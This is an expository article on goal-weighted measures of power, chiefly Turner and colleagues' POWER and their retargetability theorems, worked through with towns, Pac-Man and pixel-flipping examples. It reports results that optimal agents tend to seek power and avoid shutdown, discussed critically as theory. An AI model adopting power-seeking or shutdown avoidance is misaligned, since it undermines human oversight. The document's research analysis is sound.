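# How the choice of reward functions changes goal-weighted measures of power

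## Measuring power by averaging over possible goals

A goal-weighted measure of power scores a position by how well someone could pursue many different goals from it. Having savings raises a person's score because money makes most projects easier, and being locked in a room lowers it because the person can pursue hardly any. To calculate the score, a researcher lists possible goals, works out how well a person in that position could achieve each one, and averages the results. This reflects what philosophers call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

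The best-known measure of this kind is POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) introduced it to examine an old worry that a capable AI system would seek power almost regardless of its goals. The mathematics applies equally to a person, a company or a chess program. But someone has to choose which goals to average over and how much weight to give each one, and different choices can rank the same options differently.

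### States, policies and rewards

A traveller spends each day in one of two towns, East and West, joined by a road. The town is the *state*. Each evening the traveller picks an *action*, either staying or crossing, and a *transition* rule gives the chance of each state the next day. Here crossing always works, but if the road flooded one evening in ten, crossing would have a 90% chance of ending in the other town. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "go to West and stay there". States, actions and transitions together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the traveller got there.

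A goal is represented by a *reward function*, which here gives each state a number. A traveller who loves the sea might assign 1 to a day in West and 0.4 to a day in East. Later rewards count for less. With a *discount rate* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, tomorrow's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as today's, the next day's $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a traveller now in East who crosses to West and stays there collects 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.4, while staying in East forever yields only 4. No policy beats 9.4, so it is the *optimal value* of East under this goal.

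The word "reward" can mislead here because in machine learning it usually means the signal that engineers use to train a system, and a trained system need not end up pursuing that signal. Turner later added a note to an earlier blog post on the same results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. This criticism doesn't affect the calculation of POWER, provided that a reward function represents only a possible goal.

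### From optimal value to POWER

Suppose nobody knows which goal the traveller will have. With probability one half it is the sea-lover's, under which East has an optimal value of 9.4. Otherwise it is a goal that assigns 0.8 to East and 0.3 to West. The best plan from East is then to stay there, which gives East an optimal value of 8. The *average optimal value* of East is the mean of 9.4 and 8, or 8.7. The probabilities of the goals form the *goal distribution*.

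Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power, sets them out clearly. It gives credit for the reward of the current state, over which the agent no longer has any say. It also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + $\gamma$ + $\gamma^2$ + … add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Turner and colleagues repair both:

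$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, $V^*_R(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over goals.

Subtracting the current state's reward can change how states rank. Suppose every goal assigns the same rewards. One agent is in a state with reward 5 and must move next to a state with reward 0, where it stays forever. A second agent is in a state with reward 0 and moves next to a state with reward 1, where it stays forever. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the first agent's optimal value is 5 and the second's is 1. But the first agent's POWER is 0 and the second's is 1, because all of the first agent's value comes from its current reward.

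After today's reward is subtracted, the weights on the remaining rewards, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the factor in front, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, divides the total by that sum and so gives a weighted average of daily rewards. For the traveller in East, the sea-lover's goal gives (9.4 − 0.4)/9 = 1 and the other goal gives (8 − 0.8)/9 = 0.8, which average to a POWER of 0.9.

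The formula finds the best policy for each goal before averaging over goals. A traveller who had to pick one town before learning the goal could get a mean reward of at most 0.65, by choosing West. The gap between 0.65 and 0.9 comes from being able to choose after learning the goal, and the measure is meant to capture that ability.

Turner and colleagues also prove that a reversible move barely changes a patient agent's POWER. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 0.01, so large differences come from moves that the agent cannot quickly undo.

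### Three places compared

The main worked example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compares three states under a goal distribution that draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. For the traveller, these states are a village with no way out, a harbour with an island nearby, and one of two connected towns.

The village is a *terminal state*, which the traveller can never leave. Every policy therefore collects the same reward every day, a single uniform draw that averages 1/2. In the pair of towns, the traveller can stay permanently in whichever gives the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.

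The harbour lies in between. The traveller can stay there or visit the island, but the boat always comes back the next day. The best plan is to stay if the harbour has the higher reward and to alternate between the two if the island does. Either way, the traveller gets the larger of the two rewards tomorrow and every second day after that, and the harbour's reward on the days between. After discounting, the days with the larger reward carry $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the total weight and the days between carry $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. The POWER of the harbour is therefore 2/3 times the first share plus 1/2 times the second.

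| Place | What the traveller can do | POWER | At $\gamma = 0.5$ | At $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Stay | $1/2$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Harbour | Stay, or visit the island every other day | $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Pair of towns | Settle in either town | $2/3$ | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The order is the same at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The harbour falls further behind the towns as the traveller grows more patient, because an impatient traveller cares mostly about tomorrow, and the harbour offers as much choice for tomorrow as the towns do.

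These figures assume an agent that always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. Nobody would say that a lottery buyer has the power to win, but as Turner and colleagues point out, some policy picks the winning ticket. They offer a variant that replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually come up with for each goal. In their example, one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, and another leads to three, two of which each require one specific action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, a perfect planner gives the first branch a score of 2/3 and the second 3/4. For an agent that never finds the hidden actions, the second branch's score drops to 1/2.

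### Counting goals instead of averaging them

Another way to compare options over many goals is to count the goals for which each option is best. The *optimality share* of an option (called "optimality probability" in the papers) is the probability, under the goal distribution, that some optimal policy takes it. It doesn't depend on how much better the best option is than the others. When two options tie for best, the goal counts toward both, so shares can add up to more than 1.

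An option can lead to a state with more POWER and still be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues prove this with an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of goals and north-east for the rest.

A layout of one-way roads gives the same four numbers. From a crossroads, one road runs to First Town and another to Second Town. A traveller in First Town can stay or go on to Second Town, and a traveller in Second Town can stay or go on to Third Town. Rewards are again uniform draws and the traveller is very patient. First Town gives access to three permanent homes, and the largest of three draws averages 3/4. Second Town gives access to two, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. But a traveller should go to First Town only if they like it best. For the other two-thirds of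 goals, the favourite is Second or Third Town, and the direct road to Second Town is better because it avoids a day in First Town.

Turner gave a looser version on the podcast AXRP. Someone who can teleport everywhere on Earth except one place could use a step to upgrade the ability to include that place. The upgrade adds a little control over the future but wastes time for almost every destination.

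Optimality share is useful for predicting what an ideal planner with an unknown goal would do next, and POWER for estimating how much such a planner could achieve from its current state. A high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other without some further fact about the environment.

### Why not leave goals out?

The main alternative to a goal-based measure is *empowerment*, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines as the capacity of the information channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Turner and colleagues object that the user must pick an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead, and they show a state whose empowerment alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. They grant that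 a version based on whole trajectories might avoid this problem. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the more basic objection that channel capacity lacks a clear link to attaining goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how far even whole-trajectory empowerment can diverge from the ability to attain goals. In their example, a robot can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any of the person's four possible goals, and it blocks all four. The second freezes the switches and lets the person attain whichever goal they hold. The board scores 9 bits of empowerment and the second interface about 3.7, so a robot that maximises empowerment offers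 the board.

That seems a strong reason to include goals, though Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment. The switchboard example also depends on the list of goals, because the switches are worthless only when no goal on the list concerns them. If each pattern of switches counted as a goal, the board would offer dozens of attainable goals, compared with four for the other interface. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different family of goals gives different numbers.

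### The goals decide the order

POWER also depends on the distribution over goals, sometimes completely. If all the probability is on a single goal that assigns 1 to the village and 0 to everywhere else, the village has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The harbour and the towns have 0, because no road leads from them to the village. Turner and colleagues note that in their own example, the terminal state, which could stand for death, has the most POWER when the distribution is concentrated on the goal that rewards only that state.

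The ranking can also reverse even if the village goal is not certain. If that goal has probability $p$ and rewards are otherwise drawn uniformly, the village scores $p + (1-p)/2$ and the pair of towns scores $(1-p) \times 2/3$. The scores are equal at $p = 1/7$. Above that, the village scores higher even though it is a dead end and the towns offer a choice.

The statement "The village has less POWER than the towns" is therefore incomplete without a goal distribution. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a single distribution by comparing options across every way of swapping the rewards between states, but someone still has to decide which swaps to allow. Before that, they must decide whether a reward may depend only on the current state or also on actions and past observations, how finely to divide the world into states, and whether goals may refer to every detail or only to a few listed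 features. They must also choose the probability of each goal and the scale of its rewards. If the measure is meant to capture what people can achieve, they must choose which human goals to include.

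## How swapping rewards between outcomes produces a ranking

Turner and colleagues compare each goal distribution with all its rearrangements, so that their results don't depend on a single distribution. If a distribution favours the village, moving the rewards to other places produces distributions that favour the towns. In their theorems, they compare how many distributions favour the village with how many favour the towns.

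### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A *permutation*, written $\phi$, is a rule for moving rewards between states. One permutation swaps only the rewards of the village and East. Another moves the village's reward to East, East's to the harbour and the harbour's to the village. The *orbit* of a goal is the set of all versions of it that permutations can produce. These versions have the same rewards and differ only in which place gets each one.

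One goal assigns 1 to the village and 0 to the harbour, the island, East and West. Its orbit has five members, each rewarding a single place. The table shows the POWER of three starting points under each member.

| Place with reward 1 | POWER of village | POWER of harbour | POWER of East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harbour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Island | 0 | $1/(1+\gamma)$ | 0 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 1 |
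| West | 0 | 0 | 1 |

East has more POWER than the village under two of the five goals, less under one, and the same under the other two. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. East wins by two votes to one, and the ties count as abstentions.

Goal distributions have orbits too. Suppose the village goal has probability 1/2 and the rewards are otherwise independent uniform draws. The village then has a POWER of 0.75 and East has 0.33. Swapping the rewards of the village and East in every goal moves that probability to the goal that rewards only East, so the village's POWER falls to 0.25 and East's rises to 0.83. This orbit also has five members, and East has more POWER than the village under four of them.

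In the formal definition, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two quantities that depend on the goal distribution, such as the POWER of East and the POWER of the village. The statement $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that for every distribution $D$ under consideration,

$$\big|\{D' \in \text{Orbit}(D) : f_1(D') > f_2(D')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{D' \in \text{Orbit}(D) : f_1(D') < f_2(D')\}\big|$$

where the bars count the members of a set. This is weaker than "most" in everyday speech, because ties don't count and an even split is enough. In the table, the harbour beats East twice and East beats the harbour twice, so that orbit satisfies the inequality in both directions. The definition guarantees only that $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ in at least half of every orbit.

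If every reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the rewards leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The vote over the orbit is then a single comparison under that distribution. A theorem about "most" distributions in an orbit therefore also gives the ranking when rewards are independent uniform draws.

### Why the larger set of options cannot lose

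From the harbour, the traveller can stay there or alternate between the harbour and the island. From East, the traveller can stay there, alternate between East and West, or move to West for good. If we swap the harbour with East and the island with West, the two plans from the harbour become two of the three plans from East. East's options therefore contain a *copy* of the harbour's options.

To make this precise, Turner and colleagues describe each plan by its *visit distribution*, which lists how much discounted time the plan spends in each state. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding up gives the plan's value. Let $\mathcal{F}(s)$ be the set of visit distributions available from state $s$. Some of these never matter. Alternating between East and West, for example, is never better than settling in whichever has the higher reward. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s)$ be the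 ones that are strictly best for at least one reward function at some discount rate. Proposition 6.6 then says that if $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s')$,

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}_D(s',\gamma) \quad \text{for every } \gamma \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If one state's options include a copy of another state's useful options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most goal distributions. If the first state also has a useful option outside the copy, and $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, then it is false that the second has at least as much POWER as the first for most goal distributions. East has such an option, since nobody can settle on the island.

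The proof shows that a single swap turns every goal that gives East less POWER than the harbour into one that gives East more. For example, a goal might assign 0.9 to the harbour, 0.6 to the island, 0.2 to East and 0.3 to West. The harbour's POWER is then 0.9, because the traveller can stay there, and East's is 0.3, because the best plan is to settle in West. The swap exchanges the harbour's reward with East's and the island's with West's, so East now has a reward of 0.9, West 0.6, the harbour 0.2 and the island 0.3. East's POWER rises to 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the harbour's falls to about 0.27, because the best plan is to alternate between the harbour and the island.

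The same thing happens for any distribution $D$ that favours the harbour. Writing $P_D$ for POWER under $D$ and $\phi D$ for the swapped distribution,

$$P_{\phi D}(\text{harbour}) \;\leq\; P_D(\text{East}) \;<\; P_D(\text{harbour}) \;\leq\; P_{\phi D}(\text{East})$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.27 ≤ 0.3 < 0.9 ≤ 0.9. The first inequality holds because every plan from the harbour after the swap corresponds to a plan from East before it, with the same rewards. The last holds because every plan from the harbour before the swap corresponds to one from East after it. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that $D$ favours the harbour.

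Applying the swap twice restores the original distribution, so the swap can't turn two different distributions into the same one. In mathematical terms, it is an *injection*. Each member of the orbit that favours the harbour therefore has its own partner that favours East, so at least as many members favour East as favour the harbour.

### Where a patient agent settles

Proposition 6.6 requires two sets of plans to match closely, including in what happens along the way, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments meet this requirement. Their results for very patient agents require less, because as $\gamma$ approaches 1, an agent comes to care only about its long-run average reward, and what happens along the way stops mattering.

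Corollary 6.14 concerns places where an agent can stay forever. Let $\text{RSD}(s)$ be the set of long-run patterns available from $s$ (the letters stand for "recurrent state distributions"), and let $e_x$ be the pattern of staying in state $x$. Suppose the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and stay there, and can do the same with some other state $x'$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_D\big(\text{RSD}(s) \setminus \{e_x\}\big) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_D\big(\{e_x\}\big)$$

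where $\mathbb{P}_D$ is the optimality share for an agent that maximises average reward. In words, for most goal distributions, the best long-run pattern is at least as likely to be something other than staying in $x$ as it is to be staying in $x$. If the agent could also settle in a third state, the reverse statement is false.

If a goal makes staying in $x$ better than everything else, it gives $x$ a higher reward than $x'$. Swapping these two rewards makes staying in $x'$ better than staying in $x$, so $x$ is no longer best. The swap is reversible, so each goal that favours $x$ is paired with its own goal that does not.

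The corollary covers only where an agent ends up, so a robot that prefers not to idle in the middle of a room may still cross it. But an agent that enters a terminal state cannot leave to settle elsewhere. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-reward maximisers tend to avoid shutdown, provided that a terminal state is a fair model of shutdown and the agent could otherwise settle in another state. They leave open how far the result for optimality shares extends to an agent that discounts the future slightly.

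### Three endings in Pac-Man

One swap guarantees only an even split, but often many swaps would work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show how to count them all in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They start with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. A goal assigns a utility to each ending, and the table gives the full orbit of the goal that assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

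| Goal | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| Original, ghost and cherry exchanged | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| Original, ghost and apple exchanged | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Variant with the two fruits exchanged | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| Variant, ghost and cherry exchanged | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| Variant, ghost and apple exchanged | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

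Two goals favour dying to the ghost. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns each of them into a goal that favours the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple turns each into a goal that favours the apple. The four resulting goals are all different, so four goals favour fruit and two favour dying.

### Retargetability and the counting theorem

This count depends on *retargetability*, meaning that swapping the utilities redirects Pac-Man's choice, and not on whether he chooses the best ending. Let $A$ be the set containing only the ghost and $B$ the set containing the two fruits. Let $\theta$ be a parameter of some decision procedure, here a list of three utilities, and let $\Theta$ be the set of allowed parameters. Then $f(A \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the procedure ends in $A$.

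A procedure $f$ is *simply retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. In symbols, if $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$, then $f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$. By the same injection argument as before, at least as many members of each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

*Multiple retargetability* requires $n$ permutations, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$, for each orbit. Definition 3.5 sets three conditions, which apply to every allowed parameter $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

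1. Each $\phi_i$ turns $\theta$ into a parameter that favours $B$.
2. Each swapped parameter $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ belongs to the allowed set $\Theta$.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 says that every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many allowed parameters favouring $B$ as favouring $A$. To prove it, let $W_A$ be the members of an orbit that favour $A$ and $W_B$ those that favour $B$. Applying $\phi_i$ to everything in $W_A$ gives a set $\phi_i W_A$. These sets all lie inside $W_B$, because the swapped parameters favour $B$ and are allowed. No two of the sets overlap, because different permutations never produce the same parameter. Each is as large as $W_A$, because a permutation never merges two parameters into one. Therefore

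$$|W_B| \;\geq\; |\phi_1 W_A \cup \dots \cup \phi_n W_A| \;=\; |\phi_1 W_A| + \dots + |\phi_n W_A| \;=\; n\,|W_A|$$

In Pac-Man this reads 4 ≥ 2 + 2. It follows that at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit favours $B$ or is indifferent.

Turner and Tadepalli construct a case that shows what goes wrong without the ban on duplicates. Their rule chooses between the ghost and fruit based on how the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in that order. It favours the ghost for 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and fruit for the other three orders. Whenever the rule favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's makes it favour fruit instead. But these six swaps produce only three different orders, each of them twice, so the rule favours fruit no more often than the ghost.

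Counting swaps also strengthens the earlier results. The toy environment in the 2021 paper is essentially the traveller's map with a crossroads, from which roads lead to the village, the harbour and the towns. Turner and colleagues had proved that avoiding the village is best in the long run for at least half of each orbit. The traveller could settle in three other places, the harbour, East and West, and the village's reward can be swapped with the reward of any of them. So $n = 3$, and Turner and Tadepalli raise the guarantee to three-quarters. They suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once. Their theorem would give that figure only if the game had about a million other places to settle and the reward for each could be set separately.

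The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set. If the smaller set has two outcomes and the larger has three, only one copy fits, so the theorem guarantees only an even split. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio should be 3 to 2 in this case.

### The swapped goals must be allowed

The choice of reward functions enters through the requirement that swapped parameters stay in $\Theta$. Pac-Man's four-to-two majority assumes that all six goals in the table are allowed. If every allowed goal must value the apple least, only two remain, the one that assigns 10, 5 and 0 and the one that assigns 5, 10 and 0. The ghost is best under one and the cherry under the other, so the result is a tie. If every allowed goal must instead assign 10 to the ghost, two goals again remain, and dying is best under both. The maze and the way Pac-Man chooses are the same in all three cases.

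A set of goals is *closed under permutation* if it contains every swapped version of each of its members. The set of all possible utility assignments is closed, and the definition of simple retargetability assumes closure. Multiple retargetability requires only that the swaps used in the proof stay inside the set.

Restrictions of this kind arise whenever someone limits what a goal can refer to. For instance, if goals depend on only a few features of the world, swapping the rewards of two outcomes may produce a goal that those features can't express. The result for unrestricted goals doesn't carry over automatically, so anyone who applies the theorem has to check whether the swapped goals are still among those they allow.

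The set of reward functions can also be too broad. A reward function that assigns 0 to everything stays the same under every permutation. If a procedure favours $A$ under that function, no swap can redirect it, so the procedure is not retargetable for any set that contains that function. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude the zero function when they analyse learning algorithms.

### Choosers that do not optimise

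Turner and Tadepalli apply the same test to procedures that don't try to find the best ending. A *satisficer* picks at random among the endings that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. A *Boltzmann-rational* chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it favors better endings but sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the probability that each chooser ends up with fruit for each possible utility of the ghost. Each of the three utilities occurs in two of the six goals.

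| Chooser | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Goals favouring fruit, ghost, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best ending | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Picks the worst ending | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Satisficer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2, 0, 4 |
| Picks at random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0 |

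All but the last are retargetable from the ghost to fruit. The satisficer favours fruit for one-third of the goals and is indifferent for the rest, so it never favours the ghost. (The paper's caption gives two-thirds favouring fruit for all four procedures in the table, but the satisficer's row shows one-third.) The chooser that always picks the ghost is not retargetable because changing the utilities does not affect its choice.

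A more general theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, such as thinking of a few options at random and taking the best. If the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged, every orbit has at least an $n$-to-1 majority for the larger set.

Learning algorithms can also qualify. In one of their examples, an algorithm pulls one of five levers with fixed payoffs in each of 100 rounds. It usually pulls the lever that has paid best so far but sometimes experiments, and at the end it settles on the lever with the highest recorded payoff. If it experiments a fifth of the time, the chance that it never tries the best lever is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Swapping the first lever's payoff with any other lever's will therefore almost certainly redirect the algorithm. In each orbit,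 the payoff arrangements that favor the other four levers outnumber those that favor the first by at least four to one.

The random chooser counts as retargetable even though nobody can steer it. It qualifies because no parameter makes it favour the ghost, so there is nothing to redirect. It usually gets fruit because two of the three endings are fruit. The parameter need not be a goal either. Turner and Tadepalli include a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1. It is retargetable because 1 can be swapped with any of the other five numbers. The phrase "tend to seek power" in the paper's title therefore refers to what happens under most parameter settings, which may have nothing to do with wanting power.

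### Pairwise votes and uneven gambles

Proposition 6.6 ranks the village below the harbour and the harbour below East. Turner and colleagues warn that their results hold only for two states at a time, so most goals need not agree with the whole order. In the orbit of the village goal, for example, the village has no more POWER than the harbour under four of the five goals, and the harbour has no more than East under three. But both statements are true together under only two goals, the ones that reward East and West, so the full ranking does not hold for a majority.

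When an action leads to a gamble, a swap also has to turn it into another available gamble with the same probabilities, which Turner and colleagues note is hard when the randomness is irregular. Suppose that going right gives Pac-Man the fruit he aims for nine times in ten and the other fruit once in ten, while going left still always leads to the ghost. No swap of outcomes turns certain death into a nine-to-one gamble between fruits, so the theorem about copies does not apply.

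The majority can then reverse. Let the three utilities be 10, 0 and −100. If the ghost is worth 10, dying is best. If the ghost is worth 0, aiming for the good fruit yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so dying is still best. Aiming for fruit is best only if the ghost is worth −100. Each case covers two of the six goals, so dying is best for four goals and aiming for fruit is best for two.

### What the theorems say about trained systems

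Turner and colleagues presented their theory as a step towards understanding whether capable AI systems would seek power. That application assumes that a reward function describes what a trained system is trying to achieve, which Turner disputes in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A 2023 note limits the essay's argument to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from reward without a learned model of the world.

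Turner and colleagues added a footnote to the 2021 paper acknowledging the assumption, which they say is roughly true for a chess program rewarded only for winning but false in some other cases. Turner and Tadepalli's paper now includes a disclaimer that they use "reward function" loosely.

The disclaimers weaken the optimal-policy results as predictions about trained systems, but Theorem 3.6 can still hold as a claim about training. Let $\theta$ be the reward function that engineers use in training, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the trained system ends up in $A$. The theorem then requires that training with swapped rewards would have produced a system that behaves differently in the right way, whatever that system is "trying" to do. The five-lever algorithm meets this requirement. Turner and Tadepalli expect that more capable training methods will too, because a method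 that can't discover how to reach an outcome can't be redirected towards it. They label the further step to real systems that seek power as speculation.

Thorstad raises a different objection, that an agent will not necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The formalism can accommodate these concerns, since a reward function is meant to represent everything the agent values. A function that penalises theft heavily enough makes honesty optimal. But that function's orbit also contains versions that penalise some harmless act instead and make theft optimal, and the theorems count every version equally, however unlikely anyone is to hold it.

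## Rewards over states, observations or whole histories

The goals in the examples so far assign rewards to places or endings. A goal can also reward what someone does in a place, everything they see over time, or everything they see and do. The kind of thing a reward function scores is its *reward domain*, which determines what a permutation can swap. If rewards attach to whole journeys instead of places, a permutation swaps rewards between journeys. A traveller who can reach only one place may still have many possible journeys, each a different way to spend the time there. So an action that is bad for almost every goal in one domain can be as good as any other action in a different domain.

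### Four pixels and fifty steps

Turner gives an example in which an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam, and each action flips one pixel between black and white. In a small version, the image has two rows of two pixels and the agent acts 50 times. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, the image stays frozen for the remaining 49 steps whatever the agent does. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can keep flipping pixels until the end.

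Suppose a reward function assigns a number to each *observation history*, the whole sequence of images without the actions. Flipping pixel 1 can lead to only one history. After flipping pixel 2, the agent makes 49 more choices among four pixels, and each series of choices produces a different series of images, so there are $4^{49}$ possible histories, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$.

If a goal makes the frozen history better than all of these, swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes that one the best. No two of these swaps can produce the same goal, because each puts the highest reward on a different history. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem therefore applies with $n = 4^{49}$. In every orbit, the share of goals for which flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 is at least

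$$\frac{4^{49}}{4^{49}+1}$$

The majority remains enormous if the agent loses only some of its control. Suppose that after flipping pixel 1 first, the agent can flip only pixels 1 and 2. It can then produce $2^{49}$ histories, and the $4^{49}$ histories that follow from flipping pixel 2 first contain $2^{49}$ separate copies of that set. So at least $2^{49}$ goals, or about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$, favour pixel 2 for each one that favours pixel 1.

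Suppose that rewards attach to states and add up with discounting, as they did for the traveller. To make this a Markov decision process, let each state record the image, the step number and whether the controls still work, and let the agent stay in its final state forever. A very patient agent then cares only about the reward of the final state. Flipping pixel 1 leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 final states for an agent that flips pixel 2, one for each pattern of four black or white pixels. Keeping control is therefore at least as good as losing it for at least 16/17 of the reward functions in every orbit.

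The count of 16 patterns is too high if every action must flip a pixel. The starting image then determines whether the number of black pixels after 50 flips is odd or even, so the agent can reach only 8 of the 16 patterns and the guarantee is 8/9. The count would be right if the agent could also leave the image unchanged for a step. With either count, the majority is far smaller than it was for observation histories.

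It is smaller because a goal that adds up rewards state by state cannot give every history its own value. Roughly $4 \times 10^{28}$ histories end in each of the eight patterns, and a very patient agent values all histories ending in the same pattern equally. A goal over observation histories can value each history separately. For example, it might reward the agent for returning at step 40 to whatever image it saw at step 10, which no sum of rewards for separate images can express.

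### When the record includes actions

An *action-observation history* lists what the agent does as well as what it sees. After flipping pixel 1, the agent sees only the frozen image, but it can still press its four buttons in $4^{49}$ different sequences. Each sequence now counts as a separate history, and a goal can reward one above another. Flipping pixel 2 leads to the same number of histories.

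The goals divide evenly because each history that starts with pixel 1 pairs with the history that starts with pixel 2 and continues with the same button presses. Swapping the rewards within every pair turns each goal that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so every orbit contains the same number of each.

| What a goal scores | Distinct options after pixel 1 | Distinct options after pixel 2 | Share of each orbit that favours pixel 2 or is indifferent |
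|---|---|---|---|
| States, for a very patient agent | 1 | 8 (Turner counts 16) | At least 8/9 (16/17) |
| Observation histories | 1 | $4^{49}$ | At least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ |
| Action-observation histories | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | At least 1/2, with equal numbers strictly favouring each |

The same pairing works for any two first actions. If each action-observation history gets an independent uniform reward, each of the four pixels is the best first choice with probability 1/4, and the best later choices are just as unpredictable. Turner compares the behaviour of such an agent to random twitching. Adding actions to the record does not change the environment, so an agent that flips pixel 1 still loses all influence over the image.

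The even split depends on the environment being deterministic. A small example suggests that random environments can produce interesting tendencies, although Turner suspects they would not. Suppose an agent can choose a quiet room or a noisy one. In either room it presses one of two buttons, but in the noisy room it first watches a coin toss. Each action-observation history again gets an independent uniform reward.

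The value of the quiet room is the larger of two draws, and the value of the noisy room is the mean of two such maxima, one for heads and one for tails. Both rooms average 2/3, but the quiet room is better for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%. With two presses, each preceded by a coin toss in the noisy room, the quiet room averages 0.80 and the noisy room about 0.76. With five presses, the quiet room averages 0.97, while the noisy room stays below 0.9. The agent can always choose its favourite history in the quiet room, but the coin tosses in the noisy room may make that history impossible.

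Including actions in the histories can reverse the preference for control. Suppose the working image flickers unpredictably while the frozen one does not. Most goals over action-observation histories then favour flipping pixel 1, because a frozen image lets the agent complete exactly the series of presses it likes best. Most goals over observation histories still favour pixel 2, because the frozen image produces only one observation history.

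### Rewards for states and actions together

Many models assign rewards to *state-action pairs*, so a reward depends on both the current state and the action taken there. A traveller might then enjoy swimming at the harbour but not fishing there. This is more flexible than rewarding states alone but less flexible than rewarding whole histories, because the rewards still add up over time and so cannot give every history a separate value.

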